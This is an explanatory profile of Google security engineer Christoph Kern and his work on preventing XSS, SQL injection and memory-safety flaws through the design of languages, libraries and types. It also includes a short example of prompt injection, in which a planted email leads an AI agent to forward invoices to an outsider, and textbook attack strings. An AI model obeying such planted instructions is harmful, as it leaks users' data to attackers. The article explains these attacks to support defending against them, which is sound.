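# Christoph Kern: a career in software security at Google

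## Early career and the problems he works on, to 2012

Christoph Kern is a Principal Software Engineer in Google's Information Security Engineering organization, which looks after the security of the company's products. He has worked at Google since 2003. Security engineers read him mainly for his argument that the most common software flaws persist because programming languages and libraries make them easy to introduce. The remedy, he argues, is to redesign the languages and libraries, because telling programmers to be careful is not enough. Google has acted on this argument at scale. According to the abstracts on *Christoph Kern*, Google Research's page for his publications, the resulting methods have nearly eliminated two of the most widespread web flaws from the company's software. This is Google's own account of its products, but few companies of its size have tried anything comparable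 for as long.

Kern's work has widened over the years from flaws in websites to flaws in how programs handle memory, and more recently to AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It falls into four stages, each centered on a different problem.

### The four problems

Cross-site scripting, usually written XSS, is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's session on a website. Web pages are written in HTML, which can include scripts, small programs that the browser runs. Zaragoza (2012), in *setHTML example , unsafe ?*, asked the discussion list for Google Web Toolkit (GWT), a set of tools for building web applications, what could go wrong with a function that inserts a message into the page as HTML. Another member, Matthew Dempsky, replied that the function was fine as long as the program passed it fixed error messages. But if the program passes it a user's name, and a user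 has chosen the name `<script>alert(1)</script>`, any browser that displays the name runs the script. This script only opens an alert box, but an attacker's script could read the victim's mail or change the victim's settings, since it has the same rights as the person logged in. Dempsky also pointed out that neither the function nor any single use of it looks wrong in isolation, so a programmer has to consider the whole application to see the problem.

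SQL is the language most programs use to query their databases, and SQL injection is a flaw that lets untrusted input change the meaning of a query. *Safe Coding*, a technical report by Kern (2025), describes a program that builds its query by appending outside input to the text `SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = `. If a visitor types `7`, the database returns the rows in which x equals 7, as the programmer intended. But if the visitor types `7 OR 1=1`, the condition is true of every row, and the database returns the entire table. In the safe version, the programmer writes a placeholder, `WHERE x = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database compares x with that text and does not treat it as part of the query.

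Memory safety is the guarantee that a program accesses only memory that is validly allocated and within bounds. C and C++, in which much of the world's basic software is written, do not provide it. If a C program has an array of 42 numbers, at positions 0 to 41, and tries to read position 50, the language does not stop it. The program reads whatever is in memory past the end of the array, which might be part of someone's password. Writing past the end can be worse, because an attacker may be able to overwrite data that controls what the program does and so take it over. Another memory error, called use-after-free, occurs when one part of a program releases a block of memory for reuse while another part still holds its address and keeps using it.

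Prompt injection is the newest of the four. An attacker plants text in material an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The danger is greatest with an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the last three invoices to an outside address. If the model follows it, the agent sends the invoices. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the user's computer.

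XSS, SQL injection and prompt injection all result from a system treating outside data as instructions. The browser runs a name as a script, the database reads a form entry as part of a query, and the model follows instructions in a message it was supposed to summarise. In ordinary software, Kern traces the mistake to interfaces that accept plain strings and interpret them as code. He places several less well-known flaws in the same family, including shell injection, in which outside text ends up in a command to the operating system. A string does not record where its characters came from, so once the program has joined the programmer's words to the visitor's, the database cannot distinguish them.

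Prompt injection is harder to deal with in this respect. SQL has a strict grammar, which the placeholder uses to mark off the visitor's text. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of ordinary language, and English grammar doesn't separate a sentence to obey from a sentence to summarise.

Memory-safety violations involve no such confusion, but Kern groups them with injection because both arise from operations that are safe only under a condition the language or library doesn't check, leaving the programmer to make sure it holds. Reading an array is safe if the position lies within the array, and running a query is safe if no outsider wrote part of it. In a 2024 interview for *What's in the SOSS?*, the podcast of the Open Source Security Foundation, he added that the two problems differ in scale. A large program may query its database in tens of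 places, whereas a large C or C++ program will use stored memory addresses in thousands or tens of thousands, each of which could hide a violation.

In *Preventing Security Bugs through Software Design*, Kern (2015) told an audience at USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, that XSS, SQL injection and buffer overruns (reading or writing past the end of a block of memory) are fairly easy to understand and avoid one at a time. Preventing them across a large body of software is harder. For example, suppose an application assembles HTML in 500 places, and its programmers get each place right 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are right is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8 percent. On average the application will contain two or three flaws, and an attacker needs only one.

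The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. In 2023, cross-site scripting (XSS) ranked second, SQL injection third, and memory-safety flaws first, fourth, seventh and twelfth, although programmers had known for years how to avoid all of these flaws.

### Yodlee, then Google

Kern came to these problems through industry. According to the author note for his textbook, reprinted by the Australian bookseller Abbey's, he was a senior security architect at Yodlee, a company that supplied technology to banks and other financial firms, before he joined Google. The note gives no dates for the job. Patent Leaderboard's *Christoph Kern* lists him among six inventors on a Yodlee patent for tracking whether websites are working and reporting the results to web developers. The United States granted the patent on 11 January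 2005, after he had left for Google, but patents often take years to be granted. Judging by its title, the invention concerned reliability more than security.

He joined Google in 2003 as an information security engineer. The author note lists security design reviews and code audits first in his experience. In a design review, a security engineer checks a product's plan for ways an attacker could abuse it. In a code audit, the engineer reads the finished program, or parts of it, to find mistakes. The note also mentions building secure applications and helping product managers and engineers reduce the risks in their software. There is no record of how he divided his time among these tasks or how much of the experience dates from Yodlee.

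Reviews and audits are limited because experts must examine one product at a time. An auditor who finds an XSS flaw in a mail program does nothing to protect a photo program, and later changes to the mail program can introduce the flaw again. By 2024 Kern was describing Google to OpenSSF as a company with hundreds of applications, many of them exposed to the same attacks. The early record doesn't show when he began to see this limit as decisive. The one long text he published in those years addressed it by teaching programmers instead.

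### *Foundations of Security*

In February 2007, Apress published *Foundations of Security: What Every Programmer Needs to Know*, which Kern wrote with Neil Daswani and Anita Kesavan. Daswani, the lead author, also worked at Google and taught in the computer security certification program he had co-founded at the Stanford Center for Professional Development. Kesavan was a freelance writer. The book grew out of the Stanford curriculum, as the trade reviewer Book News noted in 2007, and was written for programmers with a few years' experience or no previous course in security. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, wrote the foreword.

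It is a short book for its range, at 292 pages and 16 chapters, and it has three parts:

- **Security design principles** covers the goals of security and the general rules for designing a system that meets them.
- **Secure programming techniques** takes up particular kinds of attack: worms and other malware, buffer overflows, client-state manipulation (tampering with data that a website has left in the user's browser), SQL injection, attacks on passwords, and attacks that cross from one website to another.
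- **Introduction to cryptography** explains encryption with shared keys and with public keys, the management of keys, and the codes and signatures that show whether anyone has altered a message.

Each part of the book ends with exercises, and the running examples are web servers and web applications. The middle part covers three of the four problems that Kern would work on over the next two decades. Buffer overflows are a memory-safety problem, SQL injection has its own chapter, and XSS falls under the chapter on attacks between websites.

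The premise was that programmers commit these flaws because nobody has taught them otherwise, and that a modest amount of teaching would go a long way. Apress' *Foundations of Security*, the publisher's page for the book, promised programmers the 20 percent of the subject that yields 90 percent of the benefit, and said that readers would become more vigilant and develop a "sixth sense" for vulnerabilities. This is sales copy, and Kern may not have written a word of it. The teaching material fits it all the same. A set of lecture slides adapted from the book, Hacettepe University's *SQL Injection*, goes from the attack to its remedies. It distinguishes attacks that expose users' data from attacks that alter critical data, and then turns to what the programmer should do:

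- Accept only input that matches a list of permitted forms, such as digits alone for an order number. Trying to list every dangerous character instead invites omissions.
- "Escape" the input, which means adding marks so that the database reads a character such as a quotation mark as plain text.
- Use prepared statements and bind variables, the placeholder method described above.

All of this advice is sound, and Kern still recommends the placeholder in 2025, eighteen years later. The textbook relies on programmers to remember to use it in every query. His later work rejects training and review as the main defence, and instead has the programming tools refuse a query built in any other way. The textbook's approach was reasonable for its readers, who were individual programmers. Most of them had no say in the design of the languages and libraries they used, so they could only learn the rules.

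Daswani (2007) announced the book on the Secure Coding mailing list in April 2007 and offered instructors free slides and source code. Teachers adopted it, and nine years after publication it was the required textbook for the University of Washington's computer security course, *CSE 484 / CSE M 584* (2016), though by then Kern had spent years at Google working on the premise that teaching security was not enough.

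### What is known of the years before 2012

There is little public record of the rest of Kern's first decade at Google. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Christoph Kern 0003*, numbered to distinguish him from namesakes) lists no paper before 2014. The gap is unsurprising, since most of what a security engineer does inside a company never becomes public, but it leaves the origin of his ideas largely undocumented.

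Two changes to the source code of GWT in 2010 came from the account xtof@google.com, the address that Kern prints under his name in *Safe Coding*. On 14 October, xtof's *Document limitations of current SafeHtmlTemplates code generator* (2010) described what the generator could not yet do. On 9 December, xtof's *Switch SafeHtmlTemplates code generator to use the stream HTML parser* (2010) changed how it reads HTML.

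The component belonged to a part of the toolkit that deals with the flaw in Dempsky's example. GWT's *Security Safe HTML* explains that the simplest protection is to insert text as text, so that the browser displays a user name without looking for scripts in it. Sometimes a program has to assemble real HTML, and for those cases the toolkit provides a type called SafeHtml. A type is a label on a value that the programming tools can check. A value with this label is supposed to be free of XSS, so a programmer who receives one need not trace it back through the whole application. Templates help to produce such values by letting the programmer write the fixed HTML and leave gaps for the rest. A parser, which breaks HTML into its parts, is useful here because a gap in ordinary text and a gap inside a script require different precautions.

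The two entries show that, three years after the textbook, Kern was working on a library that takes over a job that the textbook's approach left to the programmer. They do not establish that he invented SafeHtml, or that he had given up on training by 2010. In 2012, according to the biographical note for his USENIX talk, Kern began leading a team at Google that tries to prevent vulnerabilities through the design of frameworks, platforms and APIs, the interfaces through which one piece of software calls another.

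## Preventing web vulnerabilities by design, 2012 to 2021

Two years into the new job, Kern explained the team's approach in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), an article for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He wrote that advice on preventing XSS, "including my own", had concentrated on training programmers to handle outside data carefully, and on reviewing or testing their code to check that they had. He cited the 2007 textbook as one source of that advice. Training and review had reduced XSS at Google, but had not given reasonable confidence that even moderately complex applications were free of it. XSS was still the most common web flaw that outsiders reported to the company's Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people for finding flaws in its products.

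The team therefore tried to structure applications so that most of the code could not cause XSS even when programmers made mistakes. Experts could then concentrate on the small part that still could. Kern considered it equally important that the new rules not slow programmers down unacceptably.

### Why review, testing and analysis fell short

Kern explains the difficulty with an invented photo-sharing application. When one user shares an album with another, the second user sees a notification that includes the album's title. To display it, the program joins the title to some HTML and assigns the result to `innerHTML`, a property that sets the contents of part of a page and whose value the browser parses as HTML. If the first user has named the album `<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>`, the second user's browser tries to load an image from the address `x`, fails, and runs the code after `onerror`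 in that user's session.

The fix is simple. The program has to escape the title, replacing `<` with `&lt;` and similarly replacing a few other characters, so that the browser displays them as text. It is much harder to notice that the escaping is missing. A reviewer who sees the assignment has to trace the title from the browser code back through the server and the database to another user who typed it. The reviewer cannot assume that strings in the database are safe, because it stores both the company's own strings and strings entered by users.

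The right precaution also depends on where the text ends up. In another part of the application, when a user whose session has expired logs in again, the application returns the browser to the page the user had been viewing. It reads that page's address from the current URL, which an attacker can set by luring the user to a prepared link. If the address begins with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest as JavaScript. Escaping does not help, because an address like `javascript:attackScript` contains no special HTML characters. The application has to check that the address begins with something harmless, such as `https`.

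A large application has hundreds or thousands of these paths, and its programmers keep changing them. Static analysis, in which a tool examines source code without running it, has to follow data across several programming languages, between servers, and in and out of storage. Such tools raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and Kern reports that at Google they added little to reviewers' confidence. It is also hard to tell whether a set of tests covers every path. Static analysis and testing may well find most of the bugs, but a team that uses them cannot tell whether any remain.

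### Repairing the photo album

Kern started from an existing tool, the HTML template. In 2011 Mike Samuel and two colleagues had described templates that choose the right precaution for each placeholder, such as escaping ordinary text or checking the address in a link. These templates removed most of the danger, but programmers could still turn the protection off.

Programmers sometimes had a reason to disable escaping. In the photo application, users can write an "about me" text with fonts, colors and links. Escaping would make the formatting codes appear on the page as text, so the programmer disables it for that field. The programmer relies on the editor in the user's browser, which produces only harmless formatting. But an attacker can bypass the editor and send any HTML to the server, which does not check it. Kern suggests that such a bug could easily arise when the programmers who write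 the browser code and those who write the server code each believe the others are cleaning the HTML.

The repaired application uses four measures:

- **Strict templates.** Programmers can no longer switch off the protection, and a strict template may include only templates that are also strict. The notification now comes from such a template, which escapes the album title automatically.
- **Safe wrappers.** After a login, the program calls a function that checks the address before sending the browser there. The function also checks addresses from the company's own configuration. This is unnecessary but cheap, and it spares everyone from working out where an address came from.
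- **The SafeHtml type.** A strict template inserts a SafeHtml value without escaping it, so the "about me" text keeps its formatting. No test can establish whether an arbitrary string deserves this label, so the guarantee depends on controlling the code that creates such values.
- **A ban on the raw interfaces.** Google's build tools reject code that assigns directly to `innerHTML` or to the browser's current address, and the error message directs the programmer to the safe alternative. Kern found automatic enforcement necessary even in medium-sized projects, because violations otherwise crept in.

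On the server, a sanitizer strips the "about me" text of anything that could run as a script, and an "unchecked conversion" then labels the result SafeHtml. The conversion does no checking, so it would also label an attacker's string SafeHtml. Google therefore requires a security expert to review every use, and its build system restricts which code may call a conversion. In the photo application, the conversion is in the same small library as the sanitizer, so an expert can review the two together. Apart from shared infrastructure such as the template system, that library is the only code in the example that still needs a security review for XSS.

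Kern concedes that a reviewer may miss a bug in the template system or the sanitizer. Programmers can also bypass the types with reflection, a language feature that lets a program access an object's private fields and methods. Some rarer kinds of XSS do not come from missing escaping or validation, so the framework or the individual application has to deal with them in other ways.

The method also requires changes to existing code, whereas many researchers had been trying to find XSS in unmodified programs. Kern thought the changes were worthwhile because code that follows the rules needs only ordinary type checking and some very simple automated checks. Most of the photo application changes little. Only the "about me" field needs a new type all the way from the server to the page, and he considered such cases rare.

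### Bug counts at Google

The 2014 article gives figures for two applications, each with more than 1,000 templates. The first moved to strict templates in early 2013. Google's bug tracker received 31 reports of XSS bugs in it during 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014, all four before January 2014. The second application was partway through the move, and its count fell from 21 to nine over the same period.

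Kern calls these counts anecdotal, since code size, complexity and programmers' training also affect them. There was no control group, and the article gives no count for the first half of 2013. The smaller fall in the partly converted application fits his explanation, but two applications are too few to confirm it.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), a paper by Wang, Bangert and Kern for the International Conference on Software Engineering, provided much more data. It concerns DOM-based XSS, which arises in code running in the browser, as in the album notification. By then the team called its combination of safe interfaces and compiler checks "API hardening". The checks are deliberately crude. The compiler rejects every use of a banned interface, without tracing where the data came from. But it uses type information to avoid needless errors, for example by distinguishing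 the address of an image, which is harmless in modern browsers, from the address of a script.

Selected projects had used the checks voluntarily before Google made them mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. To keep existing programs working, the team automatically exempted files that already broke the rules, and programmers gradually cleaned these up. By the end of 2020, Google had more than a million JavaScript files, and less than 1 percent were exempt.

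Wang and colleagues followed one product whose few tens of browser programmers took about a year to convert their code. The product had 10 DOM-based XSS flaws in the year before the conversion, two during it and one in the year after. This is again a before-and-after comparison of a single product, and its team was among the first to follow the rules strictly.

The company-wide evidence comes from flaws that outside researchers reported. The study is observational because a controlled experiment was impractical at Google's size. From 2018 on, DOM-based XSS made up a steadily smaller share of the reports that Google considered urgent. This decline alone is weak evidence that the checks worked, because other security measures could have caused it, and a share can also fall when other kinds of report increase. The location of the remaining flaws is better evidence. A growing proportion of them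 were in old code exempted from the checks, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. If security had improved everywhere, the old code should have benefited as well as the new code, which the checks covered.

The new interfaces created little extra work. Between October 2018 and February 2019, programmers sent the team an average of fewer than eight exemption requests a week, while Google's repository received about 10,000 submissions a week involving JavaScript. After an initial campaign to publicize the interfaces, questions on the company's internal forum averaged one a week. Wang and colleagues conclude that programmers adapted easily, although these counts would not include anyone who struggled without asking for help.

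They also acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. JavaScript's type checking is imperfect, so a programmer can evade the ban by disguising a dangerous object as an ordinary one. They consider the risk negligible in practice, because such code looks strange and Google requires a colleague to review every change.

Kern has since reported even lower numbers. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), he recalls that ten years earlier a single large application such as Gmail tended to have tens of XSS flaws a year. By 2024, all the applications built on Google's hardened frameworks together had a low single-digit number, and some of those flaws were due to older components that were still exempt. In 2025 he reported that hundreds of complex applications had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Google Photos, which has used these frameworks from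 the start, has never had an XSS report.

The team applied the same approach to SQL injection, using database interfaces that accept only queries built from trusted text. According to Kern, the hundreds of applications that use these interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaw for more than a decade.

All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot inspect the bug tracker or the code behind them. The figures also include only reported flaws. But Google has paid outside researchers millions of dollars for reporting XSS, so the low numbers are unlikely to be due to a lack of searching.

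### Making the case outside Google

Kern also promoted the approach among other security engineers. He was a founding contributor to the Center for Secure Design at the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, and was on its steering committee by 2015. In his USENIX talk that August, he presented the XSS work and discussed how far similar designs could prevent SQL injection and other flaws.

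In September 2017 Kern gave a keynote, "Secure Design: A Better Bug Repellent", at the IEEE Secure Development Conference. In the abstract, which Iskander (2017) posted in *Keynote*, he went further than the 2014 article. He proposed treating the possibility of a certain kind of bug as a design flaw in the application's architecture and frameworks, even if no one had yet made the mistake. He said that Google had applied the resulting designs to the frameworks behind Gmail, Docs and Search.

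Another keynote that day, by Francesco Logozzo, put more weight on static analysis. He described a tool that Facebook ran on every change to a codebase of tens of millions of lines, which received thousands of changes a day. Checking every change partly addresses Kern's doubts about such tools, because it can stop a known kind of flaw from returning. But Logozzo did not present the tool as a replacement for safe design. Facebook also used libraries that were secure by default, and it aimed the tool at problems that libraries and types could not easily prevent. The two speakers differed mainly over how much would be left for analysis to find once such libraries were in use.

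### Trusted Types

Google's compiler checks protect only code that passes through Google's compilers. Trusted Types, a web standard, moves a similar check into the browser, where any website can use it. A site turns it on with an instruction that the server sends with the page. The browser then raises an error if a program assigns a plain string to `innerHTML` or another of the more than 60 interfaces that can cause DOM-based XSS. For HTML, the program has to supply a TrustedHTML value, which it can create only through a "policy", a set of conversion rules that the site's developers write. W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) explains that security reviewers can then concentrate on the policies and the code that calls them.

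Mike West, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, proposed the idea publicly in 2017. That September he submitted it to the technical reviewers of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. Krzysztof Kotowicz, a Google security engineer, developed the design further and answered most of the reviewers' questions. He told them in the discussion, *Trusted Types* (2017), that the types came from an internal Google implementation.

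Kern contributed indirectly to the Trusted Types standard. He led the team whose types served as the model, and in their 2021 paper he, Wang and Bangert wrote that the standard evolved partly from the team's work. In *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks*, Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz (2021) also credit the success of API hardening as the inspiration. Since West proposed the standard before the mandatory rollout of 2018, that success must have come from the earlier, voluntary projects. Kern does not appear in the W3C discussion, and West and Kotowicz are better described as the standard's main authors.

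In 2019 Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the HTML standard, objected to the design of Trusted Types. He argued that browsers should guard the dangerous action itself, such as moving to a new address, because a list of the interfaces that lead to it might omit one. Kotowicz was willing to add such checks, but he also wanted an error at the exact line where a programmer assigns a plain string. A security flaw would become an ordinary programming error, which the programmer could find and fix early. Another reviewer, Peter Linss, asked why the standard did not introduce new, safe interfaces and retire the old ones. West replied that developers could add Trusted Types to an existing site piece by piece, and that the site would still work in browsers without them.

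Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also doubted at first that this was the right solution. Chrome adopted Trusted Types in 2020, and Safari followed years later. In December 2025, Frédéric Wang announced in *Intent to ship* that Firefox would turn them on by default from version 148. According to *Trusted Types API* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the feature has worked in the latest versions of the major browsers since February 2026.

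The browser's check has limits much like those of Google's compiler. The W3C draft assumes that a site's own programmers are not malicious. The browser does not check whether a policy is sound, so it would accept a policy that returns every string unchanged and therefore gives no protection.

It is less clear how easily other organizations can repeat Google's results. Wang, Bangert and Kern list conditions that made the rollout easier: mandatory code review, a single repository open to nearly all staff, designated owners for sensitive files, and one set of build tools for everyone. Many organizations lack some of these. Schuster and Braun (2026) are more optimistic in *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, writing that Firefox's new features will let all developers prevent XSS without a dedicated security team or major changes to their code.

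They are optimistic partly because of a second feature, `setHTML()`, which has the browser sanitize HTML before inserting it into a page. A site can allow this function and block the unsafe ones, so its developers do not have to write a sanitizer. That may well be enough for a simple site. An application that needs HTML the browser's sanitizer would remove must still have its own policy and someone qualified to judge whether that policy is safe.

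## Memory safety and a general theory of safe software, 2022 to 2025

Kern mentioned buffer overruns alongside XSS and SQL injection in his 2015 talk, but his papers up to 2021 were about the web. In early 2024 he published two texts that dealt with memory safety in detail. That year he also told OpenSSF that memory safety was an instance of the same problem as injection, except that potential violations were far more frequent, occurring on practically every other line of C or C++.

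*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* gives an example of how such a violation arises. A programmer on a large C++ project finds that the program never releases certain blocks of memory, and adds a statement to release them, believing that nothing else needs them. But code elsewhere in the program still holds their addresses and uses them later. The program now has a use-after-free flaw in code that the programmer did not change and may never have seen. A widely used coding standard for C prohibits accessing freed memory. The rule is correct, but it would not have helped this programmer, who had no easy way to know that the change broke it.

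### The 2024 white paper

In March 2024 Kern and Alex Rebert, a Google engineer who works on reducing memory-safety risks, published *Secure by Design*, a paper on memory safety in Google's own code (Rebert and Kern, 2024). They report that memory-safety flaws cause about 70 percent of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ codebases, including Chrome and Android. The share is between 16 and 29 percent on Google's servers, which also run a lot of software written in memory-safe languages.

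Testing had not solved the problem. In 2023 a serious flaw was discovered in the WebP image library, even though fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, had covered 97.55 percent of the relevant file. The flaws that testing does find must still be fixed. Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel had found more than 5,000 bugs, and hundreds were open at any given time.

The case for changing languages depends largely on the difference between spatial and temporal safety. A spatial violation is an access outside a block of memory, such as reading past the end of an array. It is cheap to prevent, because the program can store the array's length and compare each position with it. A temporal violation is an access to memory that the program has already released. Here there is no comparably cheap check. Blocks of memory contain the addresses of other blocks, in a network that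 can become arbitrarily complicated, and a block does not record which others point to it. Rebert and Kern describe three ways to guarantee temporal safety:

- The compiler can prove, before the program runs, that no reference outlasts the memory it points to. Rust does this without slowing the program down, but programmers have to write their code in a form the compiler can follow.
- The program can keep each block until no valid reference to it remains. Java and Go do this through garbage collection, which costs time and memory.
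- The program can invalidate all remaining references when it releases a block, and stop if it later tries to use one. This also has a substantial running cost.

They call a language rigorously memory-safe if it has a clearly marked safe subset that programmers use by default, and if no code in that subset can violate memory safety, even if its author is careless. They judge that there is "no realistic path" for C++ to become such a language with temporal safety included. They also call it an open research question whether anyone can define a rigorously safe subset of C++ that is practical to use.

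Google had hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use, and Rebert and Kern thought that rewriting them would probably remain impractical. They therefore proposed memory-safe languages for new code and for components at particular risk, such as the image parser that Kern mentioned to OpenSSF. For the rest, they proposed several improvements:

- **A safer subset of C++.** Google could require programmers to initialize variables and forbid them to calculate memory addresses by hand. Code that follows such rules is also easier to move to Rust later.
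- **Better interoperability.** If C++ and Rust code can call each other easily, a team can replace one component at a time and keep shipping the product. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this work.
- **Memory tagging.** Some ARM processors can label each block of memory, and each pointer to it, with one of 16 tags, and raise an error when the two differ. A released block gets a new random tag. An old pointer still matches it one time in 16, so tagging catches most such errors but guarantees nothing.

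Google soon began adding bounds checks to the standard data structures in its existing C++ code, according to a company post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* The post repeated that C++ would not become fully memory-safe.

### A reply from the C++ committee

In *C++ Safety, In Context*, Herb Sutter (2024) responded to the general push for memory-safe languages, though he did not mention the white paper. Sutter worked at Microsoft and chaired the international committee that standardizes C++. He agreed that C++ makes security flaws too easy to write, but thought it a mistake to aim for none at all. Memory-safe languages have vulnerabilities too, and he estimated that a reduction of 90 to 98 percent would bring C++ level with them. He thought eliminating the last 2 percent was not worth losing compatibility with existing C++ code.

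Sutter wanted C++ to enforce well-known safety rules by default and let programmers opt out where necessary. The compiler would check array positions, reject code that releases memory manually, and look for common use-after-free mistakes. Teams could get some of these protections just by recompiling their programs. He also pointed out that many of the worst data breaches of 2023 resulted from misconfigured servers or badly stored passwords and keys, not from memory errors.

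Adam Shostack, who writes about threat modeling, responded in *Sutter on Safety* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He objected that Sutter was making an economic argument without explaining why a 98 percent reduction would be enough, or who would benefit from settling for it.

A 98 percent reduction also looks difficult given the white paper's figures, in which temporal flaws made up 51 percent of Chrome's serious memory-safety vulnerabilities. Even if Sutter's rules eliminated every other kind, they would have to prevent about 96 percent of the temporal flaws. If temporal flaws made up 33 percent, the share that Google's Project Zero found among real attacks, the rules would have to prevent 94 percent of them. Yet Sutter considers temporal flaws the hardest category, and says only that his analysis would catch most of the common errors. His argument about compatibility is stronger. Rebert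 and Kern disagree with him mainly about new code, and they too expected to maintain C++ for decades and wanted a safer subset of it.

The committee moved toward Sutter's approach. Sean Baxter, a compiler author, had proposed a rigorously safe subset called Safe C++. In June 2025 he said that the committee's safety group had voted to prioritize "profiles", sets of restrictions that programmers can switch on, and that work on Safe C++ had stopped (Slashdot, *C++ Committee Prioritizes 'Profiles' Over Rust-Style Safety Model Proposal*). Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, had pressed the committee to act. In *Profiles are essential* (2025), he described profiles as a response to "serious attacks on C++".

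Profiles had critics within the committee as well. *The Plethora of Problems With Profiles*, a committee paper, objected that older compilers would silently ignore the instruction that turns a profile on. The paper did not assess the analysis meant to catch use-after-free errors, which it considered too immature. Sutter reports that in C++26, the next version of the language, reading an uninitialized local variable no longer has unpredictable consequences once a team recompiles its code. But C++ still lacks a guarantee of temporal safety, so the white paper's judgment has held up so far.

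### Security and the developer ecosystem

In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Kern extends the argument beyond languages. He argues that a program's security is largely "an emergent property of the developer ecosystem that produced it", meaning the languages, libraries, frameworks, build tools and production platform. Because hundreds of applications share a few basic designs, a protection in the common platform covers all of them.

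He applies this to deployment, the work of putting software into operation. Suppose an engineer is setting up routers, firewalls and servers from several manufacturers, each with its own way of entering settings. The engineer follows written instructions but mistypes a name, changes the wrong device, and exposes an internal service to the public internet. Kern proposes keeping all the settings in files, as programmers do with source code, and letting software apply them. A second engineer can then review each change, and an automatic check can reject a forbidden setting before it takes effect, much as a compiler rejects a banned function.

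As with the web work, Google is unusually well placed to do this. Kern told OpenSSF that the company's programmers cannot practically build software without the central tools.

### *Safe Coding*, step by step

In 2025 Kern published the general theory behind this work, first in the magazine *ACM Queue* and then in a longer technical report. Kern begins with the **safety precondition**, a condition that must hold immediately before an operation runs to prevent the operation from misbehaving. For example, reading position `i` of an array requires that `i` lie within the array. A **risky operation** is one whose safety precondition the programmer has to ensure. Kern avoids the more common word "unsafe" because the operation is safe when the condition holds.

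Risk spreads from one function to another. A function that inserts its argument into a database query becomes a risky operation itself, because anyone who calls it has to worry about where the argument came from. Programmers may be calling it all over the application.

Even a programmer who remembers to check the condition can fail. Kern gives the example of a C function that adds two non-negative numbers and uses the sum as an array position. If the sum is too large for the computer's integer format, it typically wraps around to a negative number, so the programmer includes a check for negative sums. But the C standard allows the compiler to assume that such an overflow never happens. Under that assumption, two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum, so the compiler can delete the check as redundant. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this, and the finished program reads memory far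 outside the array.

A **safe abstraction** is a module that contains risky operations but whose public functions have no safety preconditions for callers to meet. The module's own code ensures that every internal precondition holds. The simplest way to do this is to check at runtime. Rust's standard list type, `Vec`, for example, compares each requested position with the list's length before reading memory. An out-of-range position causes a controlled error, which may still interrupt the program but does not give an attacker access to its memory.

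That check is useful only if the recorded length is correct and the memory is still allocated, and no quick test can confirm the allocation. `Vec` relies instead on a **type invariant**, a property that holds for every value of a type. The code that creates a `Vec` allocates the memory and records its length. None of the type's functions frees the memory while the list is in use, and code outside the module cannot access the private fields. A reviewer can verify this by reading one module, without checking the thousands of places that use lists.

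SQL injection also calls for a type invariant, because a string does not record where it came from. The following Go code, adapted from Kern's example, builds one query from a constant and another partly from user input:

```go
// Built from a constant
q1 := "SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = ?"
db.Query(q1, input)

// Built partly from user input
q2 := "SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = " + input
db.Query(q2)
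```

The first is safe and the second is open to injection, but the compiler accepts both, since `db.Query` takes any string. Kern replaces it with a function that takes only a `TrustedSqlString`. The invariant of this type is that the query consists entirely of text under the programmers' control, such as constants in the source code. Programmers create values of the type with a builder, whose `Append` function accepts only constants. In simplified form:

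```go
var good, bad Builder

good.Append("SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = ?")
safeDB.Query(good.Build(), input)  // accepted

bad.Append("SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = ")
bad.Append(input)                  // compile error: not a constant

safeDB.Query(q2)                   // compile error: plain string
```

`Append` accepts only constants because it requires a string type that is private to the module. Go converts a constant to this type automatically but does not convert a string variable, and outside code cannot convert one explicitly because it cannot name the type. Google's internal interface to Spanner, its main SQL database, works this way. The interface's builder also accepts text from trusted configuration files.

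### From logic to types

Kern took the idea from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. A standard notation is the Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It means that if condition P holds before statement S runs, condition Q holds afterwards. Let P(q) mean that programmers control every part of the query q. For the ordinary query function, the triple is:

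{P(q)} `db.Query(q, input)` {no outside text has run as SQL}

The statement is true, but it leaves every caller to prove P(q). Kern moves P into the type, so that P(w) holds for every value w of type `TrustedSqlString`. For any such w, the triple becomes:

{true} `safeDB.Query(w, input)` {no outside text has run as SQL}

The precondition "true" always holds, so the caller only has to supply a value of the right type, and the compiler checks that. Someone still has to prove that the builder never produces a value that violates P, but the proof is a short induction: an empty query satisfies P, and adding a constant to a query that satisfies P produces another query that satisfies P. With conventional verification tools, the whole development team would have to learn to write and check formal conditions. With Kern's method, only a few experts need to reason this way, and everyone else uses the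 type checker they already have.

Kern calls the method semi-formal and admits several gaps. Experts usually reason about safe abstractions informally, so they can make mistakes. The guarantee also depends on the language. Reflection and JavaScript's imperfect type checking had already limited it in the web work. Rust is stricter, but code marked `unsafe` can still corrupt a `Vec`'s internal state.

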